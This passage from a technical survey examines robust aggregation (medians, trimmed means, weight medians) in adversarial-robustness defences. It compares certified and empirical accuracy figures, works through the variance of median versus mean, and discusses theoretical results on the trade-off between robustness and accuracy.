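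CEAR has two main ways to combine the outputs. One takes the geometric median of the five lists of class probabilities, and the other takes a mean that weights each network in proportion to its certified accuracy on validation images. Smoothing treats the whole ensemble as a single classifier, so the proof works for any aggregator and doesn't use the median's breakdown point.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5. The column for radius 0 is accuracy without an attack. For comparison, the table includes results from *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), in which Horváth, Müller and colleagues simply averaged the logits of ten networks of the same design.

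| Networks and aggregator | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAR, same noise, geometric median | 70% | 58% | 44% | 25% | 11% |
| CEAR, same noise, weighted mean | 68% | 56% | 42% | 22% | 9% |
| CEAR, varied noise, geometric median | 63% | 53% | 39% | 17% | 8% |
| CEAR, varied noise, weighted mean | 68% | 56% | 44% | 23% | 10% |
| Horváth and colleagues, one network | 65.8% | 54.2% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
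| Horváth and colleagues, mean of ten | 69.0% | 60.4% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |

Sadig and colleagues conclude that the geometric median is better at small radii, where the networks are confident, and the weighted mean at large ones. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that the training noise matters instead. At all three noise levels and every radius, the median did at least as well as the weighted mean when the networks had trained with the same noise, and no better when the noise varied. Varied noise may leave some networks poorly suited to the noise used for certification, and the weighted mean can give those networks less influence. The pattern they describe does appear on handwritten digits at the highest noise level, where the weighted mean overtakes the median at a radius of 1. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the weighted mean was usually level or ahead.

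The plain mean of ten networks beats every version of CEAR in the table at all radii above 0. The comparison isn't exact, since CEAR uses half as many networks and the test procedures differ, but Horváth and colleagues found that three to five networks bring most of the benefit. They explain the benefit by variance. If the networks' responses to noise have a correlation of $\zeta$, averaging $k$ of them multiplies the variance of the margin by

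$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ten networks reduce the variance to 55% of its original value, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. Lower variance makes the ensemble's answer more consistent across the noisy copies, which enlarges the certified radius. A median has no natural advantage at this task, since its variance for many independent, normally distributed values is about 57% higher than that of the mean.

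The CEAR paper is also unclear about what its "geometric median" computes. It gives the usual definition, but a passage on running time describes averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives a geometric *mean* and is not robust. Suppose five networks are choosing between "cat" and "dog". If four give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.0001, the geometric median for "cat" is 0.9, but the geometric mean is higher for "dog" than for "cat".

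CEAR's certificates don't depend on its attack tests, which were not adaptive. Sadig and colleagues computed each attack on one network at a time and then applied it to the ensemble, without accounting for the aggregator. At an L-infinity budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 48.3% of the time against the geometric median with the same noise and 46.0% against the weighted mean with varied noise. Clean accuracy was 84.6% and 81.0% respectively. The 96.6% success rate against a single network is not a fair comparison, because that attack targeted the network directly. The ensemble results still show how well perturbations transfer, even between networks trained to differ.

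### A median of weights

A median can also combine network weights during training. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network on new images often starts to fall late in training, a problem called robust overfitting. A common remedy is to average the weights of successive snapshots of the network. *MEAT* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the median of each weight over the snapshots from the second half of training. This would not work for separately trained networks, because weights in the same position in two networks can have unrelated functions.

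The next table shows CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, first at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy and then at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy: best → last | AutoAttack: best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.2% → 80.5% | 45.6% → 42.0% |
| With averaged weights | 86.6% → 84.2% | 52.8% → 49.9% |
| With median weights (MEAT) | 87.4% → 88.5% | 55.2% → 54.3% |

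The median beats the average by 2.4 points at the best checkpoint and 4.4 at the last, without lowering clean accuracy. The result is an ordinary network, so the attacker never has to differentiate through a median, and gradient masking by the median is not a concern. Hu and colleagues argue that the median works better because it discards the outlying weights that overfitting produces, while a mean retains them. But their paper describes the averaging baseline as favouring recent snapshots in one place and as weighting all snapshots equally in another. If it favoured recent snapshots, which overfit most, part of MEAT's gain could come from using older ones. The advantage also nearly disappears with a stronger method of altering the training images. Averaged weights then give 55.7% at the best checkpoint and median weights 56.1%.

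## What robust aggregation costs in clean accuracy

Taking the median of network weights didn't reduce MEAT's clean accuracy, but most defences that use a robust aggregator lose some. The loss can come from noise added to the input, information that the aggregator discards, a network design chosen to keep corruption local, or adversarial training. Many published figures combine several of these effects, so the median isn't necessarily the cause of a large drop.

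### What the median discards

A median uses only the order of its members, so it is usually less precise than a mean when there are no outliers. Suppose the $n$ members are independent draws from a distribution with standard deviation $s$ and density $f$ at its median. The share of draws below the true median varies around one half with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Moving a short distance $h$ along the scale passes a share $fh$ of the draws, so dividing by $f$ converts that variation into a distance:

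$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{median}) \approx \frac{1}{4nf^2}$$

For a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, $f = 1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the median's variance is $\pi s^2/(2n)$, or about $1.57\,s^2/n$. The mean's variance is $s^2/n$, so a median of 157 predictions is about as precise as a mean of 100. With only five members, the median's variance is 1.43 times the mean's.

Suppose the five members of an ensemble have independent, normally distributed margins with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The ensemble gives a wrong answer when its combined margin falls below zero, which happens 6.8% of the time if it takes the mean of the margins and 10.6% of the time if it takes the median.

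The members of a real ensemble usually make many of the same mistakes, because they process the same image. Neither a mean nor a median removes the error they share. If the margins of five members have a correlation of 0.9, the median's variance is only about 1% higher than the mean's.

Heavy tails can make the median more precise than the mean. For a symmetric distribution and many draws, this happens whenever $f > 1/(2s)$, where $f$ is the density at the median and $s$ is the standard deviation. The condition holds when most draws cluster tightly but a few lie far away.

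| Distribution of the members | Variance of the median divided by variance of the mean |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.57 |
| Normal, but 10% of draws have three times the spread | 1.00 |
| Normal, but 1% of draws have ten times the spread | 0.80 |
| Laplace (two exponential tails) | 0.50 |

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. If it drops 10% of the members at each end, its variance for normally distributed values is only 6% higher than the mean's.

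If the distribution is skewed, the mean and the median converge to different values as members are added. This is why the median score for an object's class can be zero when the object fills less than half of the image. It may also be why the median lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points in the test with 17 models, while the trimmed mean lowered it by 2.2.

Skew probably also explains much of MedBN's loss of clean accuracy. Each of its medians covers up to hundreds of thousands of activations, so random error is tiny. But the network learned its weights using means, and the median of skewed activations differs from their mean.

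### Noise and denoisers

Randomized smoothing loses accuracy mainly because networks make more mistakes on noisy images. The next table shows this for ImageNet, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead removed the noise with a diffusion model and then applied an ordinary classifier.

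| Noise level | Trained on noise: clean | Trained on noise: certified at L2 0.5 | Trained on noise: certified at L2 2.0 | Diffusion denoiser: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, undefended | 76.1% | none | none | 88.6% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 82.8% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 0% | 77.1% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 19% | 60.0% |

More noise lowers clean accuracy but extends the certified guarantee to larger perturbations. Only the highest noise level certifies any images against a perturbation of length 2.0, and it lowers clean accuracy by 32 points.

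At a noise level of 0.25, clean accuracy is about 16 points higher with the denoiser, mostly because it was paired with a better classifier, which started 12.5 points ahead. Accuracy falls from each classifier's starting point by about 9 points without the denoiser and 6 with it. At 0.5 the losses are 19 and 12 points, and at 1.0 they are 32 and 29. The denoiser therefore recovers roughly a third of the loss at the two lower levels and little at the highest. These are rough estimates, since Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images.

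Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the denoiser. An earlier denoiser, built for smoothing, gave 60% clean accuracy and 33% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, worse than training on noise. The diffusion model raised certified accuracy to 71.1%. Carlini and colleagues ran it for a single step because the usual many-step process gave lower accuracy. They suggest that each extra step adds noise and can destroy information about the original image.

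The single step leaves an error of its own. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma(\epsilon - \tilde{\epsilon})$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\epsilon$ is the actual noise before scaling and $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. If the estimate is wrong by 0.1 at some pixel, the remaining error there is 0.025 at a noise level of 0.25 and 0.1 at a level of 1.0. The classifier then receives images unlike those it learned from. Their remedy is to search for noise that makes the denoised image as confusing as possible, and to train the classifier on the results. They report higher certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

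Carlini and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered some of the clean accuracy lost by adding a denoiser. On CIFAR-10, their undefended classifier had 97.9% accuracy. With the denoiser, clean accuracy fell to 88.1% in the setting for small perturbations, and fine-tuning raised it to 91.2%.

Voting itself can lower clean accuracy. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), going from one vote to five lowered the clean accuracy of two methods on ImageNet but raised their certified accuracy.

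In defences that combine noise with a median, the noise seems to cause most of the loss of clean accuracy. Median smoothing reduced the YOLOv3 detector's average precision by a third with a denoiser and by four-fifths without one, and the choice of aggregator made no difference in the image-quality test.

### Architecture and adversarial training

PatchGuard loses clean accuracy mostly because of its small receptive fields, not because it replaces average pooling. PatchCleanser keeps an ordinary network and loses less than one percentage point.

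Adversarial training is the usual alternative to robust aggregation when an attacker can change every pixel slightly. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, runs AutoAttack on each network and accepts results from adaptive attacks. In July 2026, Bunzel compared the leaderboard's adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network in each category and the most accurate undefended one.

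| Images and budget | Leader: clean | Leader: robust | Best undefended: clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024. The top four networks all use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), applied after adversarial training. It replaces any activation close to its channel's average with that average. This raised robust accuracy by 1.6 to 2.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

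The output of this step is constant near the average, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the method masks gradients and that adaptive attacks slightly reduce the leading networks' robust accuracy, but it still improved robustness in their black-box tests. The same networks without the method give more conservative robust accuracy figures of 73.7% on CIFAR-10, 42.7% on CIFAR-100 and 59.6% on ImageNet.

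Comparing each leading robust network with the best undefended network exaggerates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the two networks have different designs. Across 30 robust networks on ImageNet, Bunzel found that clean accuracy averaged 17.9 points below that of the best undefended network, but only 8.5 points below that of an undefended network of the same design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gaps were 12.0 and 7.9 points, although only 41 of the 98 robust networks had an exact match.

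Bunzel puts the CIFAR-100 leader 20.2 points below a similar undefended network, which is probably far too large a gap. It implies that the undefended network has 95.34% accuracy, the figure the paper gives for the same design on *CIFAR-10*. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100, only 5.6 points above the leader, but this gap may be too small because the leader is a larger network. For the ten CIFAR-100 networks with an exact match, the average gap was 14.0 points.

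Combining models can reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. MixedNUTS, which mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came closest to the best undefended network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with clean accuracy 4.3 points lower.

### Why robustness might require a loss of accuracy

Researchers have long disputed whether robustness has to reduce accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) gave early evidence of a trade-off. It compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to fail under smaller perturbations. The paper's fitted curve implies that the L-infinity perturbation an attacker needs shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

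Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a trade-off is unavoidable for one artificial set of data. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- A single strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

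Let $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the weak features' mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The classifier's accuracy then drops to 0.13%. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

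A median of the weak features would not help, because the attack moves all of them by the same amount. The median is also less precise, so clean accuracy falls from 99.87% to about 99.2%, while robust accuracy stays below 1%.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the fraction $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has $\delta = 0.01$, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

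The number 19 comes from inputs that a classifier cannot tell apart. Suppose the strong feature is +1 but the weak features follow the distribution for −1. Of the clean inputs labelled −1, 5% look like this, because their strong feature is wrong. Of the attacked inputs labelled +1, 95% look like this. A classifier that answers +1 to all of them gains 95 points of accuracy on the attacked inputs and loses 5 points on the clean ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. If it answered +1 when the strong feature is also −1, it would lose more and gain less.

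This limit follows from the data distribution, so more training data cannot remove it. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it with the full training sets.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images are not like this artificial example. They measured the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference in any one pixel value, between images with different labels. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10's training set is 0.212 apart, or about 54 brightness steps. The usual attack budget is 0.031, or eight steps, so an attacker who moves both images towards each other can close a gap of only 0.062.

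The separation was at least three times the usual budget in all four image sets they tested, once they set aside a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. They then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker's budget is less than $r$:

1. For each class, measure the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class. Return the class with the smallest distance.
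2. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class.
3. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$. The distance to the true class therefore stays below $r$ and every other distance stays above $r$, so the answer does not change.

The example of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet the condition. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its weak features can take any value, so the two classes overlap.

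The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but building it requires knowing every possible image of each class. Yang and colleagues could measure distances only between the images in their data sets. Tsipras and colleagues had also accepted that a perfect classifier might exist for real images. But they argued that networks could still get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and that robust training would remove that part of the accuracy.

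Prach and Lampert (2024) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* how hard it can be to learn a robust classifier even when one exists. In their example, every input has a list of features that are each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. Each input also has one tiny feature with the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature alone and always be right, but an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule.

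With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 of the large features, which can combine in 65,536 ways. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these combinations, and any learning method can only guess the rest. Average robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50.8%, barely better than chance, even though the classes are well separated and a perfectly robust classifier exists. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

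Real images are less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robustness on three standard image sets. They also found that directions in which images hardly vary contain enough information to classify clean images accurately. A robust classifier cannot use these directions, because a small perturbation can overwrite the information in them.

The experiments of Yang and colleagues also point to a problem with how well networks generalise from their training images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images and 83.5% on new ones. Under a ten-step PGD attack, these figures fell to 93.5% and 43.5%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, sometimes improved both clean and robust accuracy. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers with a method called TRADES,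 dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

Part of the observed trade-off is therefore a limitation of current training. It is still unknown whether any of it is inherent in real images, because nobody has trained a robust network that matches the accuracy of the best undefended ones.

### Accuracy and robustness in graph networks

Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked several graph defences on the Cora ML citation network and found that the more accurate ones were also more robust to changed edges. They caution that stronger defences might still show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

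Their measure of robustness somewhat favours this result. It counts only accuracy above that of an MLP, so a network with higher clean accuracy scores better even if its accuracy falls just as fast under attack.

A single design can also trade clean accuracy for robustness. Lowering the Soft Medoid's temperature from 1 to 0.2 strengthened its robustness certificate but reduced clean accuracy by 5.3 points. The comparison across defences mixes designs of very different quality, and a poor design can be worse in both robustness and clean accuracy.

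Graphs may suit robust aggregation better than images. Some real links in Cora ML join papers from different subject areas, so giving less weight to unusual neighbours can help even without an attack. RUNG's clean accuracy was slightly higher than an ordinary GCN's.

### The cases side by side

The undefended figures in this table are for the ordinary version of each system, which uses a mean instead of a robust aggregator. All figures are accuracies except for the detector's average precision and the robot's success rate.

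| Task and defence | Undefended, no attack | Defended, no attack | Robust or certified | Strength of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, median smoothing | 48.7% | 32.0% | 4.2% certified | Any attack, L2 0.36 |
| ImageNet, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 88.6% | 82.8% | 71.1% certified | Any attack, L2 0.5 |
| ImageNet, PatchGuard | 76.1% | 54.6% | 26.0% certified | Any patch covering 2% |
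| ImageNet, PatchCleanser | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% certified | Any patch covering 2% |
| Cora ML, Soft Median | 82.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% | Adaptive PGD, as many changed edges as the target has |
| Cora ML, RUNG | 82.7% | 84.0% | 70.7% | Same attack |
| CIFAR-10-C, MedBN | 85.1% | 84.8% | 77.7% | PGD with full knowledge, 20% of the batch |
| Robot putting a can into a bin, median of actions | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | PGD on the policy only, three of every seven queries |
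| CIFAR-10, CrossMax | no matched figure | 88.9% | 11.3% | Adaptive transfer attack, 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100, median of 17 models | 80.0% | 73.6% | 41.7% | PGD through the median, four corrupted outputs |
| CIFAR-100, trimmed mean of 17 models | 80.0% | 77.8% | 44.9% | PGD through the trimmed mean, four corrupted outputs |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 99.5% (different design) | 93.6% | 75.3% | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
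| ImageNet, adversarial training | 91.0% (different design) | 78.8% | 62.1% | AutoAttack, 4/255 |

The robust column cannot be used to rank the defences, because some of its figures are certified accuracy and others are measured, and the attack budgets limit different things, such as pixel changes, edges and corrupted outputs. PatchGuard and PatchCleanser can be compared directly, because both certify ImageNet accuracy against a patch of the same size, although they start from different networks.

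The difference between the two clean columns is the accuracy lost to the aggregator only when nothing else changes, as with MedBN, the robot and the 17 models. The detector also receives noisy images and PatchGuard also has smaller receptive fields, so their differences include the effects of those changes.

### Is there a typical loss?

The loss in clean accuracy from robust aggregation varies, even across controlled comparisons. The median didn't reduce accuracy in the robot test, but it lowered it by 0.3 points in MedBN on CIFAR-10-C and by 6.4 points with the 17 models. On Cora ML, with diffusion in every case, replacing the weighted sum lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for the Soft Medoid at a temperature of 1, 3.4 for the median and 11.1 for the hard medoid. In batch normalisation on ImageNet-C, using a robust estimate of the spread as well as the centre lowered accuracy by more than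 18 points.

An average of these figures would mostly reflect which experiments researchers happened to run. The loss in clean accuracy tends to be small when the members nearly repeat one another, as a robot's overlapping predictions do, and larger when a minority of members has information that the others lack.

The number of points lost can also be misleading. On CIFAR-10, the robust leader's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended network, but its error rate is almost 13 times as high (6.4% compared with 0.5%). On ImageNet, the gap is larger, at 12.2 points, but the error rate is only 2.4 times as high.

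Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Yang and colleagues point out that most inputs to a deployed system are natural, so its designer may prefer the more accurate network. If all errors are equally costly, a defence breaks even when the share of attacked inputs is

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy lost}}{\text{clean accuracy lost} + \text{robust accuracy gained}}$$

If attacks always fool the undefended network, the CIFAR-10 leader has higher overall accuracy than that network when more than about 7% of inputs are attacked, and the ImageNet leader does when more than about 16% are. With the 17 models, the plain mean still has 39.2% accuracy under PGD, so the robust aggregators gain less over it. The trimmed mean has higher overall accuracy than the plain mean when more than about 28% of inputs are attacked, and the median does when more than about 72% are. The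 robot's median lost nothing without an attack, so in that test it was worth using even if attacks are rare.
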